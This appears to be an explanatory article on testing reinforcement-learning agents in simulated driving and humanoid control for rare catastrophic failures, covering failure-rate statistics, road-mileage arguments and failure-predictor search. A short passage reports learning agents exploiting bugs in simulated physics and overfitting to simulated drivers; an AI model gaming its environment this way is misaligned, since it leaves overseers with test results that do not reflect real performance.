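# Simulated driving and humanoid control as tests for catastrophic failures in learned agents

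## Why are simulated driving and humanoid control used to test learned agents?

A learned agent is a computer program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Its rule for choosing, called its policy, is learned in training, not written by a programmer. A self-driving car may observe camera images and act by steering and braking, while a walking robot observes joint angles and sends motor commands. The policy is usually a neural network with too many adjustable numbers for anyone to work out from them what the agent will do in a given situation, so people run the agent to find out.

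Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely. The agent fails constantly at first, so engineers do most of the training, and much of the testing, in a simulator. This is a program that computes, in small time steps, how a car or a body would move and what the agent would observe next. One complete run, called an episode, begins from a starting condition, such as the shape of a road or the first pose of a robot, and ends in success, failure or a time limit.

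Total reward measures an agent's overall performance, so an agent can score well despite a rare disaster. A car that completes 9,999 trips smoothly and hits a pedestrian on the next still scores very well on most measures. Safety testers therefore choose in advance an outcome they consider unacceptable, called a catastrophic failure, and record only whether it happens in each episode. The chosen outcome is usually a collision for a car and a fall for a humanoid robot.

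Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a study from the AI laboratory DeepMind that tested both a simulated car and a simulated humanoid, put this into a short formula. Write x for the starting condition, which the tester can set, and Z for everything random that the tester can neither see nor control. The function c(x, Z) equals 1 if the episode ends in catastrophic failure and 0 if it does not. The tester draws starting conditions X from a fixed test distribution, and the failure rate is

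p = E[c(X, Z)],

the share of episodes that would end in failure if the testing went on for ever. The formula has no room for degrees. A car that scrapes a wall counts the same as one that hits it at full speed, and a car that misses by a centimetre counts as safe.

They illustrate why p deserves separate attention with a company for which a single at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. For that company, a car that causes more than one accident per 100 million miles is worse than no car, even if the ride is pleasant. Checking on the road whether a car meets that standard requires a physical car, a person behind the wheel and at least 100 million miles of driving.

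### The car and the humanoid of 2018

For driving, Uesato and colleagues used TORCS, an open-source racing game from 1997 designed for races between programmed drivers. They removed the other drivers, so a single car drives between walls on a track. The track's shape is set by 12 numbers, which give the positions and curvatures of waypoints along the road. The program generates tracks by drawing waypoints at random and discards any track that crosses itself. At each step the agent receives no camera image, only 15 numbers that summarise the car's position, its velocity and the shape of the track nearby. Its reward grows with its speed along the centre of the track, so training encourages the policy to take each bend as fast as it can without losing grip. Any contact with a wall ends the episode, brings a large negative reward and counts as catastrophic failure.

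The humanoid comes from *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a collection of standard movement tasks built on MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and touch the ground. It is a simplified human figure with 21 degrees of freedom. At each step the agent sends 21 numbers, one per joint, and receives 67 numbers that describe the figure's joint angles, its velocities and the positions of parts of its body. Uesato and colleagues chose the standing task, one of three for this figure. The three differ only in the horizontal speed required: 0 metres per second for standing, 1 for walking and 10 for running.

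Uesato and colleagues also changed the task so that testers could count falls. Tassa and colleagues' version does not define a fall. An episode always lasts 1,000 steps and each step earns between 0 and 1 point, so a body that stood for 900 steps and then collapsed would keep most of its score. Uesato and colleagues stop the episode if the head drops below 0.7 metres. The agent then takes a large penalty, and the tester records a catastrophic failure.

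Choosing the humanoid's starting poses took more care than choosing the tracks. If a pose were drawn at random from all possible joint angles, often no controller could stay upright from it, so a fall would not be evidence of a flaw in the agent. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a separate agent and recorded 100,000 of its runs. They discarded every run that ended in a fall, removed the first ten seconds of the others, and used the remaining poses, about 60 million of them, as starting poses. Every one is survivable, because the separate agent stayed on its feet after passing through it, and there are so many that the agent under test has probably never encountered the pose it starts from. The drawback is that the test is rather gentle, since it includes only states that a competent agent gets into by itself, without a shove or a slippery floor.

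Uesato and colleagues trained the agents with published methods and settings that reproduce earlier results on the same tasks. They then made the agents more reliable, because failures are easy to find in an agent that fails often. They trained the driving agent on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, which cut its failure rate roughly 20-fold. During training, this agent picked actions at random in proportion to how likely it rated them. Having it always take the action it rated most likely once training was finished halved the failure rate again. For the humanoid, they added 1,000 demonstration runs by the agent that had supplied the starting poses and used these for half of the data in every training update, which cut the rate of falls to about a quarter.

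| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Longest episode | 3,600 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Training episodes | about 270,000 for each of five learners | about 275,000 |
| Training time | 4 hours per learner | 8 hours |
| Hardware | 100 processors and one graphics chip | 32 processors and one graphics chip |
| Episodes per failure, median of five agents | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Range over the five agents | 200 to 2,700 | 60,000 to 180,000 |

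The last two rows show how far apart the domains lie. A typical driving agent hit a wall once in 1,000 tracks; a typical humanoid, in the most reliable version that the researchers could pick from its training, fell once in 110,000 starts. Someone who watched the humanoid for a day would very likely call it perfect. (Uesato and colleagues' own search method, which learns from the failures of weaker agents, needed 5 and 33 episodes to find a failure in the median case.)

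### Reasons for the choice

Much of the appeal of simulated driving and humanoid control is that the simulator can detect failures automatically. Research on adversarial examples, inputs built to make a learned system go wrong, began mostly with image classifiers. If researchers can change an image freely, a person has to look at each result and decide the right answer. Uesato and colleagues recommend simulated agents because they avoid this problem. The driving game registers when a car hits a wall, and the physics engine can detect a humanoid's fall from the height of its head. More elaborate driving simulators use rules that are nearly as simple. In Waymax (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), a simulator built from recorded traffic, two road users have collided if their rectangular outlines, seen from above, overlap at the same time step. Real cars have rounded corners, so this rule can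 be slightly wrong in close cases, but it is consistent and doesn't need a person to judge each result.

A car that never moves would pass a test that checks only for collisions, so Waymax also reports how far the agent got along its route. For the same reason, a failure rate is meaningful only if the agent is performing its task.

Simulation also makes it practical to run many tests and avoids the dangers of physical testing. In one of their experiments, Uesato and colleagues ran 8 million humanoid episodes in 231 days of processor time, or about two and a half seconds per episode. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) put the distance a car would need to drive to show a death rate comparable to that of human drivers at hundreds of millions of kilometres. A change to the software can mean gathering that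 evidence again. Road tests also expose other people to the failures they are meant to find. An adult-sized humanoid robot can injure a bystander when it falls and will often damage itself, whereas a simulated one can simply be reset for the next episode.

Testing on both driving and humanoid control is useful because they are hard in different ways. In driving, most of the difficulty lies outside the agent, since a road scene can contain almost anything and the other people in it react. Fu and colleagues identify the behaviour of other road users, more than the look of the scene, as the bottleneck for the field. A humanoid can fail even in an empty room, because it has 21 joints to coordinate and no safe default action. If its motors go slack, it falls within about a second, whereas a car on a level road rolls to a stop when the driver lets go of the controls. A testing method that works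 on both is therefore unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of either one. The 2018 pair had this advantage only in part, since the TORCS car had no other road users to deal with, but it did provide a hundredfold spread in how rare the failures were.

Tassa and colleagues warn that simulated physics can become unstable, mostly because the program advances time in steps, and that learning agents are good at finding and exploiting such flaws. Karl Sims had observed the same in 1994 with simulated creatures that he evolved, which would eventually exploit any bug that leaked energy. Tassa and colleagues ran a variety of learning agents on every task and revised the design until the physics was stable and at least one agent solved the task as they intended. An agent may stay upright or fall because of a bug, and in either case the result may not carry over to a real machine.

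### Driving simulators since TORCS

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source simulator that gives the agent a city to drive in, where TORCS gives it a road. Designers modelled the streets, buildings and vehicles by hand, and the user chooses the car's sensors and the weather. An agent can drive from camera images, through traffic that reacts to it. Nine years later, CARLA is still the usual choice in academic research. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) calls it the "de facto standard" for closed-loop driving research. Lambertenghi and colleagues found it in 45 of their 235 studies, while the two next most common simulators appeared in 16 each. They had selected studies that deal with the difference between simulation and reality, so the count does not cover the whole field. TORCS still receives updates, but it is absent from their list of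 simulators used in at least five studies.

In hand-built simulated cities, traffic behaves the way a programmer thought it should. Using logs of real driving addresses this weakness. Waymax draws on more than 100,000 nine-second snippets of real driving, which record the position and speed of every car, cyclist and pedestrian in view. It sets up the scene from the first second of a snippet, then hands control to the agent under test and to models of the other road users. Partly because it doesn't render camera images, it can simulate one step of a scene with up to 128 moving objects in under a millisecond on a graphics chip.

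When a simulator replays recorded traffic, the other cars move, but nothing the agent does affects them. If the agent brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind drives straight through it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a summary by the robotaxi company of what its engineers have learned, compares this to stepping into a video. A test is closed-loop when the agent's actions change what it observes next, and all serious testing for collisions must be closed-loop. How realistic such a test is depends on the models of the other drivers. Waymax's built-in model keeps each car on its recorded path and adjusts only its speed, based on the gap to the car in front and how fast that gap is shrinking, so a simulated driver can brake for the agent but cannot swerve. Fu and colleagues also found that agents trained by reinforcement learning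 can overfit to simulated drivers, learning to exploit habits that real drivers do not have.

Simulators then split over speed and realism, which *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes as a trade-off. Abstract simulators such as Gigaflow and PufferDrive reduce the world to boxes and lines seen from above and run at hundreds of thousands of steps per second. Others produce realistic sensor data but run far more slowly. The paper's own simulator, Gigapixel, is in between. It shows the agent a driver's-eye view of a world made of plain boxes, at about 50,000 steps per second on one graphics chip.

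The most realistic simulators have changed the most in the last few years, because neural networks now do work that 3D artists used to do. One family of methods, called 3D Gaussian splatting, reconstructs a recorded drive as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs of colour, which a computer can then draw from new viewpoints. Reconstructing a scene once took hours of computation. *Instant NuRec* (2026) describes a network that does it in a single pass, with a thousand to ten thousand times less computation, and writes the scene in a format that AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator, can load within seconds. The picture still breaks down when the simulated car strays far from the original route, because the cameras recorded only what they passed.

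Generative models fill such gaps by generating scenes the cameras did not record. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a simulator built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating interactive 3D worlds. The simulator produces both camera images and the distance readings of the car's laser scanner. Engineers can request conditions in plain language, such as snow in a tropical city, and the published examples include an elephant in the road and a tornado. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* pointed out that the company published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with the announcement, so the only evidence of the simulator's realism so far is Waymo's own claims and videos.

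*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes how such a generator fits into a closed-loop test. The agent sends its driving plan to AlpaSim, which calculates the new positions of the car and other road users. AlpaSim passes these to the generative model, which draws the next camera frames and returns them to the agent. Because AlpaSim records where everything is, a program can still check for collisions, whereas a person would have to judge them if the test produced only generated images.

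By late 2026, researchers were commonly testing the same agent on several of these platforms. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) released a camera-only policy trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data in under a day, on one machine with eight graphics chips. A single command, released with the policy, runs it with the same weights on six benchmarks, including AlpaSim. Most earlier fully open models either needed separate tuning for each benchmark or were limited to one.

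### Humanoid simulators since the Control Suite

Humanoid control has a simpler history because the simulated body has hardly changed. *Beyond Isolation* (2026) still describes the Control Suite as one of the most common benchmarks in robot control. It reports results on the suite's Humanoid Run task and on the newer HumanoidBench, which has more complex tasks, including handling objects. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses the standing task, with the same 67-dimensional observations and 21-dimensional actions as in 2018.

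One computer can now simulate many more of these bodies. That 2026 paper uses the standing task from MuJoCo Playground, a version of the suite rebuilt for graphics chips. In 2018 the physics ran on ordinary processors, each working through its own episodes, while a graphics chip updated the policy. NVIDIA's Isaac Gym put the physics on the graphics chip as well, and *AGILE* (2026) traces the development from Isaac Gym to its successor, Isaac Lab, and to MuJoCo Playground. The chip advances thousands of copies of the robot at once, collects their observations in one batch, runs the policy on the whole batch and applies all the actions together. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) explains that running the simulation, learning algorithm and experiment code all on the graphics chip also saves the time needed to copy data back and forth.

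*Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) trained 4,096 copies of a soccer robot named Bez in parallel in Isaac Gym, and reports a speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times over simulators that run on CPUs. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) trains a walking policy for physical humanoids in 15 minutes, whereas learning to stand took eight hours in 2018.

The purpose of humanoid simulation has changed along with its speed. Tassa and colleagues built their humanoid to compare learning algorithms, not as a design for a real robot. The bodies in Isaac Lab are often models of existing robots, and the policies trained on them are then used on those robots. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (Gao, Pagnucco and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the simulator family that includes Isaac Lab, describes simulation as core infrastructure for robotics research. Testing has received less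 attention than training. *AGILE* notes that recent software frameworks for humanoids mainly address faster training and compatibility between simulators, and it lists repeatable evaluation among its own additions.

### Are these toy tasks?

An obvious criticism of the 2018 domains is that they are too simple. The car drives alone on the track and receives its surroundings as a list of 15 numbers. The humanoid only has to stand still, and it starts from a pose in which that is possible. Even the failure rates are unrealistic, since a real car that hit something once in every thousand trips would be off the road within days.

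Simple simulations of driving and humanoid control can be run enough times to measure an agent's failure rate closely. Researchers can then check whether a method that estimates the rate from only a few thousand episodes is accurate, which they can't do for a real car because nobody knows its true failure rate. Uesato and colleagues ran 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes of plain random testing, which measured the two rates to within about 5 and 20 per cent respectively, and then compared the quicker estimates with these results. Realistic benchmarks seldom allow this. Fail2Drive, the CARLA benchmark of Gerstenecker and colleagues, has 200 routes, and they drive each route three times per agent. An agent that fails on average once in a thousand runs would more likely than not complete all 600 without failing.

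Faster simulators have made brute-force testing more practical than it was in 2018. At the pace Uesato and colleagues reported, their 20 million humanoid episodes would take one ordinary processor about 580 days. If the speed-up measured on the soccer robot held for testing as well as training, one graphics chip would need between half a day and six days. The 5 million driving episodes, at 3,600 steps each, come to 18 billion steps. An abstract simulator that includes other cars and runs at 200,000 steps per second would finish them in about a day. Gigapixel, which renders a boxy driver's-eye view, would take a little over four days, though a large policy network would add to that. Brute-force driving tests therefore no longer need an empty track, but they still need a simulator without realistic images.

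The objection still has some force, as the formula for p shows. On an empty track, nearly all the danger is in x because little is random once the 12 numbers are drawn, so a method that learns to recognise dangerous tracks can do well. In traffic, much of the danger arises after the start, when another driver does something unexpected. That danger is in Z, which the tester in Uesato and colleagues' set-up can neither see nor set. A method can therefore pass every check on the empty track without being able to account for a lorry that pulls out halfway through a drive.

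## How many ordinary test runs does it take to see a rare failure?

In plain random testing, which research papers call vanilla Monte Carlo, the tester draws starting conditions from the test distribution, leaves everything else to chance, and divides the number of failures by the number of runs to estimate the failure rate. The tester needs no theory of what makes the agent fail. The estimate is right on average whether the danger lies in the starting condition or arises later, as when a lorry pulls out halfway through a drive. But when failures are rare, the method needs many runs, because almost every run ends well and adds very little information.

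### The chance of seeing nothing

Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. One run is then clean with probability 1 − p, and N runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^N. For small p, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), so

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np).

The chance of seeing no failure depends only on Np, the expected number of failures. If a car crashes on one track in 1,000 and the tester runs it on 1,000 tracks, Np is 1 and the chance of seeing no crash is e^(−1), or about 37 per cent. The chance falls to 13.5 per cent with 2,000 tracks (2/p runs) and to 5 per cent with 3,000. Uesato and colleagues mistakenly give the chance for 2/p runs as more than 50 per cent in an appendix.

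*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) concludes that a test of 1/p runs cannot reliably distinguish a car that crashes with probability p on each run from a car that never crashes, because the first car can easily complete the test without crashing too.

The typical humanoid of 2018 fell once in 110,000 starts, so a test of 10,000 runs would produce no falls 91 per cent of the time. A test of 300,000 runs, which is longer than the agent's whole training, should produce 2.7 falls on average but still has a 6.5 per cent chance of producing none. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one fall, the tester needs about 330,000 runs, which would take one processor nine and a half days.

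### What a clean record proves

In practice, the tester doesn't know p and has to work out how large it could be after N runs without a failure. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in N runs. Setting e^(−Np) = 0.05 gives Np = ln 20, or about 3. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that p is below about 3/N.

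Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is well known in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when others report operations with no complications, and recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can rule out a death rate above 3 per cent, but cannot rule out a rate of 2 per cent.

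In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain that "95 per cent confidence" here means a record with no failures would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of occurring if the failure rate were above the stated limit. It does not mean that the agent has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, because that probability also depends on how plausible it was, before the test began, that the agent was safe.

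### Seeing, bounding and estimating

The number of test runs needed depends on whether the tester wants to find a failure to study, show that the failure rate is below some limit, or estimate the rate. To make the table's rows comparable, the second row uses the failure rate of the typical car or humanoid as the limit.

| Aim, at 95 per cent | Runs | 1 in 1,000 (car) | 1 in 110,000 (humanoid) |
|---|---|---|---|
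| See at least one failure | 3/p | 3,000 | 330,000 |
| Show that the rate is below a limit L | 3/L, all clean | 3,000 | 330,000 |
| Estimate the rate within a factor of three | 4.7/p | 4,700 | 520,000 |
| Estimate the rate within 20 per cent | 96/p | 96,000 | 10.6 million |

The first two rows have the same numbers, but the second is harder to achieve because the agent has to get through the whole test without failing. A humanoid that falls once in 110,000 starts on average has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 330,000 runs without a fall. One that is ten times as reliable still falls at least once in about a quarter of such tests. To allow for a single fall and still support the same limit, a tester needs to plan about 520,000 runs.

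Uesato and colleagues asked how many runs it takes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three in 95 per cent of attempts. Plain random testing needed 510,000 runs for the humanoid and 11,000 for the car, while their weighted method needed 15,000 and 750. The humanoid figure can be checked by hand. A tester should expect 4.6 falls in 510,000 runs, and any count from 2 to 13 gives an estimate within a factor of three. Nearly all misses come from seeing one fall or none, which happens about 5.5 per cent of the time. The car's 11,000 runs are more than the table gives for a crash rate of 1 in 1,000. That figure would fit an agent that crashes once in about 2,300 tracks, which is within the range of the five agents they tested.

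A factor of three is a loose standard, since estimates of 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 300,000 would both count as correct for a true rate of 1 in 110,000. Halving the relative error takes four times as many runs, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of failures seen. Even ranking agents is difficult. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid this way, 36 finished without a fall and tied for first place.

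### Why the average hides the problem

Most researchers report an agent's average reward, and for ordinary tasks this works well. The standard justification is Hoeffding's inequality, a result about averages of independent outcomes. If every run has a loss between 0 and a, then after n runs the chance that the true average loss exceeds the measured one by ε or more is at most

exp(−2nε²/a²).

To reduce this chance to δ, the tester needs n = a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) runs. If losses range from 0 to 1 (a = 1), a margin of 0.01 (ε) and a 5 per cent risk of error (δ) require about 15,000 runs. This number doesn't depend on how complicated the agent or the task is.

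The required number of runs is proportional to a². In Uesato and colleagues' example, a company weighs one accident against 100 million good miles, so a is 10^8 instead of 1 and the number of runs grows by a factor of 10^16. This overstates the difficulty, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible losses and would hold even if half of all trips ended in a crash. Accounting for the rarity of crashes reduces the factor to hundreds of millions, which is still impractical.

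The average score from a test can be misleading. If a car earns 1 point for each good mile, loses 100 million points for each crash, and crashes twice per 100 million miles, it loses an average of 1 point per mile and should not be driven. In a 10-million-mile test, it has an 82 per cent chance of not crashing and scoring an average of +1, the highest possible. One crash brings the average down to −9, and more crashes lower it further, so no test of that length can give the true average of −1.

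Counting crashes separately keeps the perfect score from being mistaken for proof that the car is safe, but the test still has to be just as long. By the rule of three, 10 million miles without a crash show only that the car crashes fewer than 30 times per 100 million miles. The company in the example can tolerate one crash over that distance.

Training has the same weakness, since the learning algorithm also works from sampled episodes, which seldom include a failure it could learn to avoid. Average reward usually climbs fairly steadily during training, but the humanoid's failure rate improved less steadily. Uesato and colleagues found that keeping the last version would not have given them a reliable agent.

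### The same arithmetic on the road

For road tests, a mile takes the place of an episode. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, took human drivers as the standard. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

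n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10^(−8)) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. This is the rule of three before rounding. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years. Fleets have grown since then, and Waymo's had driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles by 2026.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, and a test that allowed for one death would need about 435 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars 400 years to drive. If the cars are 20 per cent safer than people, a test of 5 billion miles has a 50 per cent chance of demonstrating it, and a test of 11 billion miles has an 80 per cent chance. If they are 5 per cent safer, an 80 per cent chance requires 215 billion miles.

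Less serious outcomes are common enough to measure. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, to show that it does no worse than human drivers on that measure. But a fleet is unlikely to drive that far without a minor crash, and Google's cars had 11 crashes in their first 1.3 million miles. Minor events also don't necessarily predict deaths. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise this problem for disengagements, the moments when a safety driver has to take over. A car that keeps to quiet roads will have few disengagements, and near-accidents probably don't predict accidents in the rare, difficult cases.

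Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want a stricter standard, a car a thousand times safer than a human driver, and estimate that testing it would take 30 billion miles. That is only 1/p, so by the rule of three the fleet would need about 90 billion. The arithmetic holds, but they have an interest in making mileage look hopeless, because they work for Mobileye, which makes driving systems, and offer a formal set of driving rules as the alternative to counting miles.

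Road evidence is also weaker than its mileage suggests, because the formula assumes independent runs. A tester can draw each simulated episode independently, but each moment on the road depends on the one before. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, analyse a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let a car's planned manoeuvre go ahead, and they call independence approximate at best. They also show that an assessor who is trying to be cautious can still end up too optimistic if the log records that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or intervened needlessly.

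### When the software changes

All these numbers apply to one fixed agent. The usual statistical methods require the failure rate to be the same during the test and afterwards. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that assessors therefore treat any change to the car or its surroundings as cancelling the earlier evidence. A twelve-year test would then have to restart after every update to the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply this rule to a single changed line of planning code, since nobody can know whether the new line has introduced a new failure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise counts only tests of the same software version and calls for some road testing of each version.

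Starting again from zero is too strict if engineers have good reasons to trust the car before it drives. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much such reasons reduce the test miles needed. Suppose the engineers are 90 per cent confident, from the design and from checks on its safety systems, that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. The most cautious assumption consistent with this is a 10 per cent chance that the car is slightly worse than a human. Clean miles then have to raise the odds that the car is the safer kind from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles. If the engineers start with 10 per cent confidence, the odds have to rise from 1 to 9 to the same 19 to 1, which takes 476 million. The required mileage therefore depends heavily on the engineers' initial confidence, which the road test doesn't supply.

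They then asked what happens if the company replaces the software after those 69 million clean miles. If the engineers are certain the new version is no worse than the old one, it needs no further miles. If they are 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million. That is more than the original version needed, because the engineers had strong grounds for expecting the first version to be extremely safe but assume only that the second is probably no worse.

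Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues found that old miles are more useful when the new version is probably no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's true failure rate was. In their examples, more clean miles with the old version then always raise confidence in the new one. Adding an independent monitor that can stop the car meets this condition, since it should only remove failures. Even then, old miles alone cannot guarantee more confidence in the new version than the engineers have that it is no worse. It is harder to argue that a retrained neural network is no worse, because it may fail in situations that the old one handled.

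Testing of simulated agents also has to start again after each retraining, because the new policy has its own failure rate. The 330,000 runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fall would take about seven hours on the 32 processors that trained the humanoid, compared with eight hours for the training itself.

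## How can the failures of weaker agents show where a strong one fails?

A learned agent fails far more often during training than afterwards, and the training program can log every failure with almost no extra work. Uesato and colleagues used these logs to train a second, much smaller model, called a failure predictor, to estimate how likely the agent is to fail from a given starting condition. They then tested the finished agent only where the predicted risk was high. They call this a continuation approach because it first solves an easier problem, predicting the failures of agents that fail often, and then applies the solution to a related agent that rarely fails.

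### From training log to test

For each training episode, the log records the starting condition, whether the agent failed, the stage of training as a fraction between 0 and 1, and the amount of random noise added to the agent's actions. The noise makes the agent try new things, but it also causes failures that have little to do with the starting condition. Uesato and colleagues discarded the early episodes, in which the agent fails very often, and kept the last 150,000 for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

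As before, x is the starting condition, and θ now stands for the stage and noise level. The predictor f(x, θ) returns a number between 0 and 1, and training brings it as close as possible to the true probability

f*(x, θ) = P(failure, given starting condition x and agent θ).

For driving, the predictor is a neural network with four layers of 32 units. The humanoid's log contains few failures by the most reliable agents, so its predictor instead finds the 32 logged cases most similar to a new one and averages their outcomes, giving closer cases more weight. If nothing in the log is similar, the predicted chance of failure moves towards one half, which is very high for an agent that almost never falls. The search therefore tends to test unfamiliar poses instead of treating them as safe.

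With a perfect predictor, the quickest way to find a failure would be to pick the single most dangerous starting condition and run the agent on it repeatedly. With an imperfect one, that condition might be harmless, and the tester would repeat a safe test for ever. Uesato and colleagues therefore draw new candidates for every run:

1. Draw 1,000 tracks, or 10,000 humanoid poses, from the test distribution.
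2. Calculate the predicted risk for each one.
3. Run the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. If the agent does not fail, go back to the first step.

Every candidate comes from the test distribution, so plain random testing could eventually find any failure that this method finds.

### Why not learn from the finished agent?

Training the predictor on the agent under test would be simpler, but the typical humanoid falls once in 110,000 starts, so collecting even 100 falls would take about 11 million episodes.

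Older statistical methods for rare events also have problems here. In the cross-entropy method, the tester runs a batch of tests, keeps the 10% that came closest to disaster, draws the next batch from similar starting conditions, and repeats. Subset simulation splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. To study floods that top a three-metre wall, an engineer first finds conditions that bring the water to one metre, then searches among those for conditions that bring it to two, and finally over the wall.

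Both methods need a score that shows how close each run came to failure. A yes-or-no outcome gives every safe run the same score, so the tester can't pick out the closest tenth of runs or set an intermediate threshold. Until the first failure, the tester is just testing at random. Uesato and colleagues estimate that the cross-entropy method would need significantly more than 300,000 episodes on the humanoid.

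A failure predictor doesn't have to learn from yes-or-no outcomes, because a simulator can also record how low the humanoid sank or how far the car strayed from the middle of the road. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, used such measures in their tool Indago, which also trains its predictor on the training log. They tested a parking agent, a walking humanoid and a small simulated car that drives from camera images. For agents whose logged failures were few or no longer useful, they compared a predictor trained on yes-or-no outcomes with one trained on a graded measure. Out of 100 tests, the graded version found on average 12 humanoid failures and 10 driving failures, compared with 3 of each for the yes-or-no version.

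In parking, both versions found 3. The graded measure there was episode length, and a long episode may only mean that the car started far from its space. A graded score therefore helps only if it measures closeness to failure, and someone who understands the task has to choose it.

### Why the order of the predictions matters more than their size

A predictor trained on weak agents will usually overestimate how often a strong one fails. Uesato and colleagues use a simplified case to explain why this does little harm. Suppose the probability of failure is the difficulty of the starting condition multiplied by the weakness of the agent:

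f*(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ).

Suppose an agent's chance of crashing is the track's difficulty multiplied by the agent's weakness, and track A has difficulty 0.8 and track B 0.2. An early agent with weakness 1 crashes on 80 per cent of its attempts at A and 20 per cent at B. The finished agent, with weakness 0.001, crashes on 0.08 per cent and 0.02 per cent. If a predictor needs a fixed number of crashes to learn which tracks are difficult, the early agent produces them 1,000 times as fast.

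The predictor may still get the finished agent's weakness badly wrong. If it puts the weakness at 0.1 instead of 0.001, it predicts a crash rate of 8 per cent on A and 2 per cent on B, both a hundred times too high. But A still ranks above B, so the search runs the same test. This kind of error also cancels out when testers use the predictor to estimate a failure rate.

Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues at Waymo (2022) relied on the same property in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*. They trained a model to predict which recorded traffic situations lead to collisions or near-misses in simulation. They discarded most of the safe examples, leaving 80,000 alongside 5,600 dangerous ones, so the model's scores are far too high to read as probabilities. They left the scores uncorrected and used them only to rank the situations and sort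 them into ten groups.

### The search experiment

The table compares the median number of episodes that the search and plain random testing needed to find a failure in the same five agents per domain. Brackets show the range.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random testing | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| Search with the predictor | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |
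| Time, plain random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, search with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Speed-up, including that training | 27-fold | 61-fold |

These are long-run averages for each agent, based on 20,000 guided episodes and 5 million random ones, so they don't depend on a few lucky finds.

On the humanoid, the guided search needed about 3,000 times fewer episodes than random search but was only 770 times faster, not counting the time to train the predictor. Each guided episode took about 11 seconds, compared with 2.5 for a random one, probably because the program had to draw and score 10,000 poses first. The extra time would hardly matter on a physical robot, where every run needs equipment and supervision. The predictor also needs training only once, so finding a second failure in the same agent would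 take another six minutes.

Drawing more candidates made the search more efficient. Uesato and colleagues first set the numbers at 1,000 and 10,000 without tuning them, then tried ten times fewer and ten times more. A predictor can find a failure only if the batch contains one. With 10,000 poses per batch and one fall in 110,000 starts, only about 9 per cent of batches contain a pose from which the agent would fall, so even a perfect predictor would need at least about 12 runs on average. The last column gives this limit for an agent with the typical failure rate.

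| Domain | Candidates per run | Median runs to a failure | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 100 | 23 | 11 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 2 |
| Driving | 10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Humanoid | 1,000 | 173 | 110 |
| Humanoid | 10,000 | 33 | 12 |
| Humanoid | 100,000 | 11 | 2 |

The humanoid predictor came within a factor of three of the limit at the main experiment's setting. The gap widens with larger batches, where small ranking errors determine which pose comes first.

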